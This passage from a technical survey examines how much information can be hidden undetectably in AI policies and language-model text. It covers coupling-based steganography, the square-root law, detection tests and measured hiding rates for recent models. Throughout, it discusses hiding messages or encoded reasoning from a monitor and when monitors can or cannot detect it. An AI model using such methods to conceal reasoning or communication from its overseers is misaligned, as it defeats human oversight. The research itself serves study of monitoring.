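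Some tasks never have two equally good outputs. Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, study a controller that steers a continuous system, where the cost grows with the square of the system's state and of the control input. Each state has one best input and any other input raises the cost, so they conclude that there is "no free lunch". If the receiver sees the state exactly, the controller can do no better than add a random-looking signal to the best input. For a system with one variable, their result implies that a 10 per cent increase in cost allows at most about 0.07 bits per step, and a doubling of the cost at most half a bit. Unlike with the four answers, even the first bits raise the cost noticeably here, because the system's own noise drowns out a small signal.

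### Markov coding games

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) had earlier studied a receiver who sees the actions as well as the states. In the paper's "Markov coding game", the sender gets a random message and then plays an ordinary game unrelated to the message. The receiver studies the full record of play and guesses the message. Both players earn the points from the game, plus a bonus, ζ, if the guess is right.

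In the simplest example, there are two equally likely messages, and the sender makes a single move worth 4, 3 or 0 points. The players earn a bonus of ζ if the receiver identifies the message. If the sender always takes the 4, the receiver has to guess, and they earn 4 + ζ/2 on average. If she takes the 4 for one message and the 3 for the other, they average 3.5 + ζ, so communicating is worthwhile when ζ is more than 1. But two players who learn by trial and error may never discover this. Once the sender has learned always to take the 4, the receiver has no reason to pay attention to her move, so she gains nothing by varying it.

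The paper's method avoids this problem by training a policy for the game alone, with rewards for points and for the entropy of its actions. A temperature setting controls the balance between the two. The sender then uses minimum-entropy coupling to match messages to actions, which leaves the expected points unchanged when averaged over the possible messages.

The researchers tested this in three games:

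| Game | Task | Message | Result without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGrid | Cross a 4 × 4 grid within 8 moves | One of 8 to 128 possibilities (3 to 7 bits) | Best or nearly best score and accuracy, even with 128 messages |
| CodeCart | Balance a pole on a moving cart | A 16 × 16 black-and-white image (256 bits) | Perfect image and maximum score at some temperatures |
| CodePong | Play the video game Pong | A 22 × 22 black-and-white image (484 bits) | Perfect image and maximum score at some temperatures |

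A player in CodeGrid can send a message without lowering its score because more than 300 routes earn the full score. The shortest take six moves, three in each direction, and there are 20 of these. The rest use the two spare moves for a small detour. The choice of route can therefore hold about 8 bits, slightly more than the largest message needs. Even so, a player trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and paired with a receiver that decoded perfectly, got only slightly more than half of the 128 messages across.

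CodeCart and CodePong had only two actions each, neither of them redundant, so the capacity to hide information came from the many different sequences of moves that keep a pole upright or return a ball. When the researchers made the games replace some actions with random ones, CodeCart's score stayed at its maximum but the hidden image contained errors. In CodePong the image stayed perfect but the player began to lose, though it still won about 80 per cent of its games with 5 per cent of actions replaced. Each of these results is an average over ten runs.

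Sokota and colleagues used both games again in their 2024 paper on couplings, this time with GPT-2 text as the messages. They trained two policies for each game, and all four scored perfectly in 100 games out of 100 each while sending messages. A new coupling method, which took into account how likely each text was, produced fewer decoding errors than the older one.

### Seeing actions and seeing only states

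A receiver who sees every action gets the message without errors, so the entropy of the policy is the limit on how much information can be hidden. The limit is lower if the receiver sees only the states and different actions can lead to the same state. In Lucky Wheel, a player who chooses her actions by flipping a coin could send 1 bit per step to someone who saw her actions, but 0.8 bits to someone who saw only the pointer.

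Chen and Gündüz (2026) point out in *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* that text generation falls under the first case. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so anyone who compares the text before and after can see which token the model added. If an AI agent also runs commands, a receiver who sees only their effects would be in the second case.

The guarantee for Markov coding games is an average over messages, so sending a particular message may earn more or fewer points than the ordinary policy. This matters if someone sends the same message repeatedly, such as a mark identifying the owner of a policy. Chen and Gündüz also prove that a random key shared with the receiver solves this problem. Averaged over the key, each action has its ordinary probability for every message, even though the receiver sees only the states.

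The method was tested in three simulated environments with 64 to 1,000 states. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), action frequencies differed from the ordinary policy's by 0.03 or less, and the rewards were nearly the same. In one comparison, the receiver recovered a 10-bit message 99 per cent of the time after 50 steps. Decoding generally improved as the policy became more random.

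### Score and detectability are separate budgets

So far, only the task score has limited how much the sender can hide. A monitor who knows how the model normally behaves adds a second limit, and a sender can stay within one limit while exceeding the other.

Suppose that, in the four-answer example, the model normally gives the first of the two best answers 80 per cent of the time, the second 20 per cent, and the others never. A sender who keeps to these frequencies can hide about 0.72 bits per answer without lowering the score or leaving a statistical trace. If she uses the two answers equally often, she can hide 1 bit per answer. The average score is still 1, so grading would not expose her, but someone who counted how often each answer appears could notice the change.

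Each extra bit she hides adds exactly one bit of KL divergence, and here both come to 0.28 bits per answer. For k equally good answers, choosing evenly among them increases both the hidden information and the divergence by log₂ k bits minus the ordinary entropy. Over a hundred answers, she would hide 28 more bits and create a divergence of 28 bits, which is more than enough for a warden who knows the normal frequencies to detect.

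How much hiding lowers the score also depends on how the model normally chooses answers. If it already samples them with exp(10 × score) weights, its average score is about 0.983 with or without a message, and a sender can hide 1.49 bits per answer without changing how often each answer appears. The developer has already accepted the 0.017 loss from random sampling. If the model normally gave only the two best answers, the same scheme would lower the score by 0.017, and the first answer scoring 0.9 would expose the sender.

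The full problem is therefore to maximise the hidden bits while keeping the average score above V and the divergence below a limit ε. When ε is zero, the sender again uses a coupling, and the capacity is the entropy of ordinary output. When ε is large, only the score constrains the sender, and the capacity is C(V) from the four-answer table.

Wu and colleagues' training penalised any departure from the target policy's action frequencies, even if it lost no points. Their networks may therefore have avoided some harmless variation, so the reward losses the researchers measured could overstate how much hiding a message must reduce reward.

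### Long text and imperfect grading

These models are hard to apply to a language model's output. Wu and colleagues' capacity theorems assume a process that keeps returning to a limited set of states, but a text never returns to an earlier state, because its state is everything written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are also about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of only 100 tokens, which is too many to list and grade. The lesson about equally good outputs still holds, but the number of such outputs has to be estimated.

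The count also depends on the grader. If a grader can't distinguish the answer worth 0.9 from the two worth 1, it gives all three top marks. The sender can then hide log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits with no loss of measured score, although true quality falls by 0.033 on average. Software tests have the same weakness when they accept slow or untidy code as readily as good code. If a grader instead scores "big" 0.01 higher than "large" for no good reason, the two no longer tie exactly, but hiding a full bit lowers the measured score by only 0.005 on average.

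Small losses are also hard to measure. If a model passes 80 per cent of its tasks, its pass rate on a thousand tasks typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. A fall of 1.7 points, equivalent to the 0.017 in the example, would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

An average score can mask rare but severe failures. In a long proof or program, one badly chosen token can ruin everything after it, so a sender who must occasionally use a weaker option needs to know which ones are safe. The formulas take the value of every option as given, but a model has to estimate these values while it writes.

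Finally, the message in these models is unrelated to the task. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) extends Markov coding games to a sender who receives the message through a link of limited capacity, but the message still comes from outside. In encoded reasoning, a model that hides an intermediate result in its output could score higher than if it had not written the result down at all, and C(V) does not include that benefit.

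## When hiding must leave a statistical trace

A coupling leaves no trace because the sender knows exactly how often each word would ordinarily appear. If her figures are slightly wrong, she shifts the odds a little wherever the message decides a word. No single word reveals the hiding, but the shifts add up. Anderson suspected in 1996 that the safe rate of hiding might fall towards zero as the warden sees more text, and researchers later proved how fast it falls. Their theorems are the best theoretical support for the idea that hiding has an unavoidable drawback, though the drawback they establish is detectability rather than lower quality.

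### The square-root law

Suppose a text has n places where either of two words fits equally well, and the writer ordinarily uses the first with probability p. Hiding a message changes that probability by a small amount δ. One word becomes slightly too common and the other slightly too rare, and to a first approximation the evidence from the two cancels out. What remains is proportional to δ², and the total divergence, in bits, is about

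D ≈ nδ² / (2p(1 − p) ln 2).

To stay hidden, Alice must keep D below some limit, so δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n as n grows. In a doctoral dissertation on hiding messages in digital images, Filler derives a limit on the message's length from this. Alice uses her key to pick a fraction of the places, sets those according to the scrambled message, and leaves the rest alone. δ is proportional to that fraction, so the fraction must also shrink as 1/√n. The number of hidden bits is n times the fraction, so it grows only as √n.

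For example, suppose the first word ordinarily appears 60 per cent of the time, but only half the time where a message bit decides:

| Places in the text | Hidden bits | Missing uses of the first word | Normal variation (one standard deviation) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 49 | 3 bits |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 98 | 3 bits |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 98 | 12 bits |

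A text four times as long can carry twice as many hidden bits at the same risk of detection. If Alice instead keeps hiding one bit per ten places, the shortfall in the longer text is four standard deviations. A warden who accuses anyone more than two standard deviations short would wrongly accuse only about 2 per cent of writers who hide nothing, and would miss only about 2 per cent of those who hide bits at Alice's rate.

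By Filler's theorem, if the altered fraction shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, a warden who counts symbols can make his errors as rare as he likes, given enough text. If it shrinks faster, the divergence tends to zero and no test works. The sender can also convey information by choosing which places to alter. This raises the limit on message length to √n log n, so four times the text carries slightly more than twice the message. Filler extends the law to sources in which each symbol depends on the one before, provided that the sender alters symbols independently of one another. In an experiment on JPEG images, the largest message that left a detector wrong 10 per cent of the time grew as the usable size of the image to the power 0.53, close to the predicted 0.5.

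The law describes how the safe message grows with the length of the text, but its size at any given length depends on how wrong the sender is about the odds. Alice did badly in the example because she treated a 60/40 choice as an even one. If she had believed the odds were 59/41, she could have used a coupling at all 10,000 places and hidden about 9,800 bits, with a divergence of only 3 bits. With an error that small, the square-root limit starts to restrict her only in longer texts.

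### When the law does not apply

Ker's *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010) contrasts the law with the perfectly secure case, where the safe message grows in proportion to the length of the text. Over a million of the 60/40 choices, a sender who knew the exact probabilities could hide about 970,000 bits. A sender who thought the odds were 59/41 could use only about a tenth of the choices without exceeding 3 bits of divergence.

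Most work on the square-root law concerns photographs. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, points out that nobody knows the statistics of digital media perfectly, so every practical scheme for hiding information in them is imperfect. A sender who alters a photograph also has to start from an existing image. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can write the covertext herself can break the square-root law and hide a number of bits proportional to the text's length. A program that samples from a language model is in this position, because it writes the text and has access to the model's probabilities.

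Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls it a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt", since they rest on fairly restrictive assumptions about how the sender hides the message, and other models allow the amount of hidden information to grow linearly. The two views are compatible if the law is about a sender's errors. A program with the right probabilities can eliminate these errors, unlike someone hiding a message in a photograph. A language model that had to estimate its own probabilities as it wrote, without such a program, would make errors, so the law would apply to it.

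The standard version of the law also assumes that the warden knows the covertext distribution exactly and the sender does not. Ker's *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) finds a similar law when the warden's knowledge is imperfect too, so the warden's ignorance doesn't by itself restore linear growth.

### Senders who can only draw samples

Some senders can obtain ordinary texts but not their probabilities. A person using a chatbot through a web page, for example, can ask for another reply but can't see how likely each word was. Hopper and colleagues' scheme lets such a sender hide information without leaving a trace, but the computation required doubles with each extra bit.

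In *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) prove a lower bound on the number of draws needed by any method meant to work for every source. To hide w bits in each document, the sender needs at least c × 2^w draws per document, where c is about 0.18 for a secure and reliable system. A "document" is whatever she draws at once, such as a sentence. The proof uses sources in which only some of the possible documents ever occur. If the sender writes a document she hasn't drawn, it may be one that never occurs, so she has to keep drawing until she gets one that fits her message. They also give a scheme that needs 2^w draws per document, which nearly matches the bound.

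The number of draws doubles with each extra bit hidden in the same document, not with each extra bit in the whole message. Spreading 20 bits over 20 sentences, one bit each, takes about 40 draws instead of the million needed to hide them all in one sentence. A sender can hide a long message with roughly twice the normal computation, as long as her text is also long and each sentence could reasonably have been written in several ways.

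Each source in the proof of the bound is easy for a sender who knows its structure, so the bound leaves open whether any single source is hard for every sender. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, construct such a source. Its documents contain digital signatures that the sender can't forge, so she can only pass on documents she has drawn. They show that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can hide more than a slowly growing number of bits per document in this source. They also describe a source that an efficient program can generate and that allows much higher rates.

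Language models are among the easier sources when the sender can see their probabilities, because she then doesn't need the repeated draws, as *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) notes. Withholding the probabilities therefore forces an outsider to use repeated draws to hide a message, but it doesn't make the resulting text worse.

Samples must also fit the text already written, because a sentence that is ordinary by itself can still be a strange continuation. In *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich model a source whose output depends on its earlier output. They find that a sender who considers too little of that earlier output can suffer "catastrophic results".

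### A bound from Kolmogorov complexity

Another argument that hiding must leave a trace concerns single texts instead of probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. No program can compute K(x) for every string x.

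*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* had used this measure to show a limit on the sender's method. It proves that for some very complicated sources, any perfectly secure method that hides a fixed share of bits per symbol needs a program whose length grows exponentially with the length of the text, in effect a database of possible texts. It suggests that natural language may be such a source. A particular language model is not, because it is a program of fixed size that gives every probability.

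Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, applies the measure to the output instead. An encoder rewrites a covertext M₁ as a stegotext M₂ with the same meaning and a hidden payload P. The theorem states that

K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n),

where n is the combined length of the two texts and the last term is a correction that grows very slowly. Hiding a thousand random bits would make the text about a thousand bits more complex, however cleverly the encoder spread them.

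The argument depends on how "the same meaning" is defined. Shportko's definition requires a description S of the meaning from which a program can reconstruct either text with only a constant number of extra bits. This is much stricter than ordinary synonymy. If a text has 20 places where two words would work equally well, about a million versions share its meaning in the ordinary sense, and picking one takes 20 more bits. S must therefore specify the wording too, and because the receiver can extract the payload from M₂, it must also specify the payload.

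The next step in the proof is that M₂ determines S because S determines M₂. That doesn't follow, because different values of S could give the same M₂, just as different dictionaries can have the same first word. But even if M₂ did determine S, there would be another problem. If M₁ also determined S, as a text normally determines its meaning, then M₁ would determine the payload. A later step assumes that M₁ gives no information about the payload, and both can be true only if the payload is trivial.

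The argument is consistent in one version, where a reader can recover both the payload and the exact wording of M₁ from M₂. M₂ must then contain the information in both, so the inequality holds. This applies to an encoder that must preserve the original text so that someone can restore it later.

A sender who samples her text has no original to preserve. In the example with 20 synonyms, ordinary sampling uses random bits to make the 20 word choices, and a sender with a message uses ciphertext instead. Either way, the text takes about 20 bits to describe beyond its meaning. The complexity doesn't rise because the ciphertext replaces randomness that was already there.

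This is why the theorem, properly restricted, doesn't conflict with perfect security. K assigns a number to each text, as a grader does, even though nobody can compute K. If stegotext and covertext have the same distribution, their complexities do too, so the average can't be higher for stegotext. Shportko mentions that perfectly secure systems exist, but also applies the theorem to watermarks that a model's developer adds during generation. Shportko concludes that these watermarks can't fall below a certain level of detectability, but a coupling is a counterexample to a claim that broad.

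The theorem describes hiding accurately when the model uses no randomness that a message could replace. If a model always picks the most likely token, its reply has a very short description given the model and the prompt, and any hidden message adds its full length to that description. Ordinary sampling uses "random" numbers, but computers usually generate them from a short seed, so an ordinary reply also has a short description given the model, and a long hidden message could raise its complexity. A monitor could exploit this only by distinguishing the generator's numbers from true coin flips, which is infeasible if the generator is secure. Complexity can therefore rise without any practical test detecting it.

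### The perplexity test

Shportko proposes perplexity as a measurable substitute for K. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and equals 2 to the power of the average surprise per token, in bits. The test used a related score called Binoculars, which other researchers designed to detect AI-written text. Binoculars compares how surprising the text is to one model with how surprising one model's predictions are to another.

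Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rewrote 300 short passages from a novel to hide three bits in each sentence, and a paraphraser then reworded the results. The mean score was 1.65 for the encoded passages and 1.34 for the paraphrases. The difference was statistically significant (t = 5.11, p < 10⁻⁶), and Shportko takes it as support for the theorem.

The theorem, however, compares a stegotext with the original covertext, whereas this test compares it with its own paraphrase. Paraphrasing by a language model may lower the score of any text, with or without a hidden message, and the test didn't check for this by paraphrasing plain passages. The paraphrases also kept part of the message, which may have made the measured difference smaller. A decoder still read 55 per cent of their sentences correctly, compared with 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

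The difference is also too small to help a monitor much. The score fell in 63.3 per cent of the pairs, so a monitor who had both versions and picked the higher-scoring one as the encoded text would be right less than two times in three, and a real monitor has only one version. Most importantly, the encoder made no attempt to keep words at their ordinary frequencies, so the result doesn't show whether a sender who does match those frequencies leaves a trace.

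### What the monitor compares the text with

Every claim that a text is detectable assumes some ordinary text to compare it with. *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2021) separates two gaps that a single comparison can conflate: the gap between natural human text and the model's distribution, and the gap between the model's distribution and the stegotext.

A coupling closes the gap between the model's ordinary output and its output with a hidden message, but not the gap between the model's output and human writing. A monitor who compares the text with human writing may well find a difference, and *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (2024) reports that detectors can tell real-world text from stegotext even when the method preserves the model's distribution. But the monitor would find the same difference if nothing were hidden. He learns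 only that a machine wrote the text, which he already knows if he is monitoring a machine. Hiding fewer bits doesn't make the text more like human writing, so it doesn't help someone who wants to pass as a human writer.

Some early evidence that hiding information damages text came from methods that left both gaps open. In *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* (2018), perplexity rose with the number of hidden bits for nearly all the methods tested, as the text moved further from the human-written training data. *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (2019) traces a similar problem to methods that in effect choose tokens by flipping fair coins, which can expose the sender within a few tokens when the model strongly favours one option. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe a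 shift since then towards provably secure methods, several of which leave the model's distribution unchanged at every step. They still list unrealistic security evaluations among the open problems.

Passing one comparison can make another harder to pass. *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems* (2022) describes earlier findings that the more natural a text seems to people, the worse it does on statistical tests. No sender can pass every comparison perfectly, because a text source can't match two different distributions at once. If Alice adjusts a model's output to resemble human writing, she moves it away from the model's own distribution, and a warden who has the model can measure the change.

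A developer monitoring its own model would naturally compare the output with what the model would have written without a hidden message. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) uses the same standard, counting a method as secure if its output is indistinguishable from the model's ordinary random sampling. This comparison favours the sender most, because she can know the model's sampling distribution exactly.

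The developer might instead compare the model with another, such as a trusted earlier version. But training changes word choice for many reasons. If the earlier version used "can" half the time and the new one uses it 60 per cent of the time, a thousand choices will separate them by about six standard deviations even if there is no message. As Anwar and colleagues argue, normal reasoning varies so much between models and training methods that a reference taken from one may not hold for another. They reproduce a very oddly worded passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the oddity is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. More samples from o3 could show whether such wording is common for that model, but not whether it hides anything.

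## How many bits working systems have hidden in model output

A single coupling table for an 80-bit message would need about 10²⁴ rows, one for each possible value, so working systems hide part of the message in each token. How many bits they can hide depends on how much entropy the model's output has and how much of it the method can use.

### Iterative coupling

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used iterative minimum-entropy coupling (iMEC), which splits the ciphertext into small blocks, such as eight blocks of 10 bits. Each block has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely to the receiver at first. For each token, the sender picks the block about which the receiver is most uncertain and makes a table that couples the block's possible values with the possible next tokens. The sender then draws a token from the row for the block's actual value. The receiver makes the same table and uses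 that token's column to update the probability of each value. The sender can compute the same updates, so both always agree on which block comes next. After enough tokens, the receiver is almost certain of each block's value.

The researchers tested iMEC on GPT-2, on a speech generator called WaveRNN, and on Image Transformer, which generates small pictures. They hid random 80-bit ciphertexts, ran each test 1,000 times, and compared the results with those of three earlier methods. The first, arithmetic coding, runs a data-compression technique backwards to expand random bits into text. The second, Meteor, adapts arithmetic coding and re-encrypts the remaining message after each token. The third, adaptive dynamic grouping, divides the possible next tokens into groups of nearly equal total probability and uses the message to select a group.

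iMEC's output diverged from ordinary output by no more than the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic, as the proof predicts. The divergence was many orders of magnitude larger for arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping, and Meteor also did worse than iMEC on realistic material. A later comparison on GPT-2, in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, put the divergence at about 0.0002 bits per token for adaptive dynamic grouping, 0.002 for arithmetic coding and 0.04 for Meteor. If these figures add up from token to token, 1,000 tokens written with Meteor would diverge by about 40 bits, which is plenty for a warden who knows the model's probabilities.

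iMEC is perfectly secure, yet with 20-bit blocks it hid more bits per token than any other method tested on text, speech and images. Adaptive dynamic grouping hid more than iMEC only on artificial random noise. In the range-coding comparison, however, arithmetic coding did better than iMEC, using 99.8 per cent of GPT-2's entropy while iMEC used 71 per cent. The two tests used messages of different lengths and sampled from different sets of GPT-2's tokens, and iMEC's efficiency also depends on its block size, so they don't settle which method hides more.

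Larger blocks made iMEC more efficient but slower. With 10-bit blocks, coupling took about a tenth as long as running the model itself. With 16-bit blocks it took about as long, and with 20-bit blocks roughly ten times as long. Fewer than one bit in a million came out wrong. Arithmetic coding and Meteor got stuck in an apparently endless loop in about 3 per cent of runs. The researchers discarded those runs, which may have made the two methods look better than they are.

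Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also estimate that iMEC could hide 225 kilobytes in 30 seconds of speech, but this can't be right. At 24,000 samples per second, 30 seconds of speech contain 720,000 samples, with 0.35 bits of entropy each. No perfectly secure method can hide more than the total, which is 252,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes. They probably meant 225 kilobits, which is about 28 kilobytes and would use 89 per cent of the available entropy. That could still be a small compressed picture, because speech has so many samples, even though each one is almost entirely predictable.

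The GPT-2 figures are now mainly of historical interest. With its full vocabulary available, GPT-2 had an entropy of nearly 6 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among about 60 equally likely tokens each time. Its output could hide so many bits because this entropy was so high. High entropy probably also explains some other high rates, such as that of Yan and colleagues, whose method hides at least one bit in every character, or several bits per word, using a small neural network that generates text one character at a time.

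### Methods for newer models

A more capable model is often nearly certain of the next token, so each token can carry little of the message, and methods that decode each token separately lose much of that capacity. Pang and Bai give Meteor's guaranteed rate as half the entropy minus half a bit, so it guarantees nothing when the entropy is one bit or less. Meteor did better in practice, hiding 0.36 bits per token out of about 0.67 available in the output of Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta.

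Newer methods keep the leftover information and combine it with what later tokens reveal. Range coding treats the whole message as one large number. Each token narrows the range the number can lie in, and a random shift taken from the key keeps every token at its ordinary probability. Pang and Bai's method, list decoding, keeps a list of up to about a million possible messages. A token with a probability of one quarter rules out about three quarters of the list. The program then refills the list, normally by doubling it twice. Each doubling replaces every remaining candidate with two longer ones, one with a 0 added and one with a 1. They prove that this loses at most a few hundredths of a bit per token when the message is long.

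*Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* uses a similar list but doesn't need the model's probabilities. It needs only a model that accepts a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices so that the receiver can repeat them. A fourth method, from *Shifting-Merging* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also accumulates information over many tokens.

| Method | Model and text | Entropy (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token | Entropy used |
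|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMEC | GPT-2, web text | 5.83 | 4.16 | 71% |
| Range coding | GPT-2, web text | 5.93 | 5.93 | 100% |
| Range coding | Llama 2, web text | 3.52 | 3.57 | 101% |
| Shifting-merging | Llama 2, paragraphs | 2.41 | 2.37 | 98% |
| Shifting-merging | Mistral, paragraphs | 1.60 | 1.40 | 87% |
| Adaptive dynamic sampling | Qwen2, English questions | 2.06 | 1.88 | 91% |
| Adaptive dynamic sampling | Llama 3, English questions | 0.70 | 0.66 | 94% |
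| List decoding | Qwen2, English instructions | 1.59 | 1.60 | 99% |
| List decoding | Llama 3, English instructions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 99% |

No method can use more than 100 per cent of the entropy, so figures slightly above that come from random variation in a limited number of samples. In these tests, the best methods hid nearly as many bits as the theory allows, so a better method could hide almost no more without changing the output's distribution.

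Sokota and colleagues improved iMEC in a different way in 2024. The original method requires a message made of independent parts, such as encrypted bits. Their autoregressive coupling also accepts messages whose parts depend on one another, such as English sentences. It accounts for how likely each continuation is, so a predictable word uses very little of the covertext's entropy. In their tests, this hid messages at substantially higher rates. The guarantee depends on how well the assumed probabilities describe the messages people actually send.

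### Speed and errors

Hiding a message can take about as long as generating ordinary text. Pang and Bai's program took 0.052 seconds per token on Llama 3, compared with 0.058 for ordinary sampling. Range coding hid about 1,555 bits per second on GPT-2 and 146 on Llama 2, which is much larger and takes longer to produce each token. At the slower rate, hiding a 256-bit cryptographic key takes less than two seconds.

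iMEC did much worse on newer models. The researchers behind adaptive dynamic sampling reimplemented it and found that it took between 3.5 and 5.9 seconds per token, over a hundred times as long as their own method. The researchers put this down to vocabularies larger than GPT-2's, which make the coupling tables larger. That fits Llama 3 and Qwen2 but not Mistral, whose vocabulary is smaller. The receiver also recovered only 84 per cent of the bits correctly on Llama 3 and 88 per cent on Mistral when the models answered English questions. Guessing would get half of them right.

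The researchers attribute these errors to iMEC's decoding method, which picks the most probable value for each block. In the original test, iMEC kept generating text until very little uncertainty remained. The later test capped replies at 500 tokens, so some errors may have come from replies that ended too early. Adaptive dynamic sampling and list decoding made no errors in any of their tests.

Adaptive dynamic sampling's speed depends on running the model locally. It may need as many as 512 draws for a single token. On the researchers' own machine, the model could compute the probabilities once and then make all the draws with little further computation. Someone using a remote service would probably have to send a separate request for each draw, which is the burden the lower bounds on sampling-only methods predict.

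### Measurements of text quality

These tests measured the text's perplexity and its variety, which is the number of different short word sequences as a share of all such sequences. They also checked whether people or trained classifiers could pick out the stegotext. None of them graded the replies for correctness or usefulness, so they can reveal a faulty program but provide little direct evidence about task scores. The argument that scores stay unchanged still depends on the proof that the distributions match.

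Perplexity changed little and in no consistent direction. With range coding, the median was 82.8 on GPT-2, compared with 81.1 for ordinary sampling, and 75.2 against 75.0 on Llama 2. The range-coding figures are medians because a few extreme texts can shift an average a long way. With list decoding, average perplexity was lower than normal on Mistral (2.11 against 2.34), higher on Qwen2 (3.81 against 3.52), and the same on Llama 3. Pang and Bai also ran seven other methods on Mistral, all meant to leave the distribution essentially unchanged. Their averages ranged from 2.04 to 2.99, so differences of a few tenths don't show that hiding a message made the text better or worse.

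When Llama 3 wrote Chinese social-media text, ordinary samples had an average perplexity of 3.38, while six hiding methods averaged between 4.14 and 7.49. This looks like a loss of quality, but all six methods were compared with the same set of ordinary samples. If that set had unusually few texts with very high perplexity, every method would look worse than it was. A second set of ordinary samples would help to check this.

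In the range-coding test, three evaluators couldn't tell which texts contained a hidden message. For each model, they judged 250 texts with a message and 250 without, and were right between 47 and 51 per cent of the time. Trained classifiers did no better. The texts were probably short, since the 128-bit messages in the main test take only about 22 tokens on GPT-2, and short texts are harder to judge.

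The classifiers also couldn't use length as a clue, because each stegotext had the same number of tokens as its ordinary counterpart. Outside the test, length could help identify stegotext, because the range-coding program stops generating text as soon as the message is complete, even in the middle of a sentence. The text can therefore end where ordinary output would not, even though every token is chosen with its ordinary probability. Adaptive dynamic sampling avoids this by generating text until it ends naturally.

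### How much entropy newer models have

Because the best methods use almost all the available entropy, capacity now depends mostly on the model and its settings. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, spreads its probability over many continuations. Fine-tuning on examples of good replies and on people's preferences then concentrates that probability on the kinds of reply developers want.

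Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base and fine-tuned models on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and story writing. Fine-tuning generally reduced the entropy, both per token and over the whole reply, by an amount that depended strongly on the task. Cheng and colleagues prove that the entropy of a whole reply, which limits what a perfectly secure method can hide in it, equals the average sum of the entropies of its next-token choices:

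H(N, Y | X) = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N],

where X is the prompt, Y the reply, N its length, and H₁, H₂ and so on the entropies of the successive choices. E stands for the average over possible replies. The decision to stop is one of these choices, so even the length of a reply can convey information.

Fine-tuning may reduce the room for a message in a whole reply by less than it reduces the room per token, because fine-tuned models tend to write longer replies. Their entropy per token also stayed steadier through a text, while base models tended to become more predictable as the text went on. After fine-tuning, the link between entropy and variety of meaning became nearly three times as strong, so a message hidden in a chat model's reply would tend to influence what the reply says as well as how it is worded.

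The hiding tests show a similar fall in entropy, though they can't isolate its cause. The base version of Llama 2 had an entropy of about 3.5 bits per token when it continued web pages, compared with about 0.67 for Llama 3 when it answered instructions. The models and tasks both differ, so fine-tuning accounts for only part of the gap. The task alone makes a large difference, since Llama 3's entropy was about twice as high for Chinese social-media text as for answers to English questions.

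Bai and colleagues suggest that entropy has been falling as models improve, and *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) also describes the lower entropy of modern models as a limit on hidden messages. Bai and colleagues' evidence for the trend is weak. They tested three models, and the oldest, ChatGLM2, had lower entropy than Llama 2, which came out a month later. They did find that lower entropy can reduce a method's efficiency. Their method used 98 per cent of the entropy on Llama 2 but 87 per cent on Mistral.

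The number of bits a system can hide also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that makes a model's choices more or less predictable. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results to add up to one. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 then have probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16, and the entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.62 bits. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy would fall from 0.47 to about 0.10 bits. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces entropy by a larger proportion when one token is already much more likely than the other. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding, and there is no entropy left.

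The tests of range coding, adaptive dynamic sampling and list decoding all used a temperature of 1 and the full vocabulary. There would be less entropy in a product that used a lower temperature or excluded unlikely tokens than in these tests.

Reasoning models write much longer texts. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) measured entropy in 2,000 chains of thought from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. It averaged 1.27 bits for 85 per cent of the tokens and 1.13 bits for another 7 per cent, and was lower for the rest. The overall average must therefore be between about 1.16 and 1.25 bits. Entropy was higher when another model scored the same text, at 1.98 bits for the largest group of tokens. QwQ-32B's own entropy is the relevant figure for capacity, because it measures the probabilities from which the tokens were chosen.

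### An estimate by kind of text

A rough estimate of capacity is:

hidden bits = number of tokens × entropy per token × share of entropy used.

For example, 1,000 tokens with an entropy of 0.5 bits each and an efficiency of 90 per cent could hold 450 bits. Measured values give higher totals for most kinds of prose:

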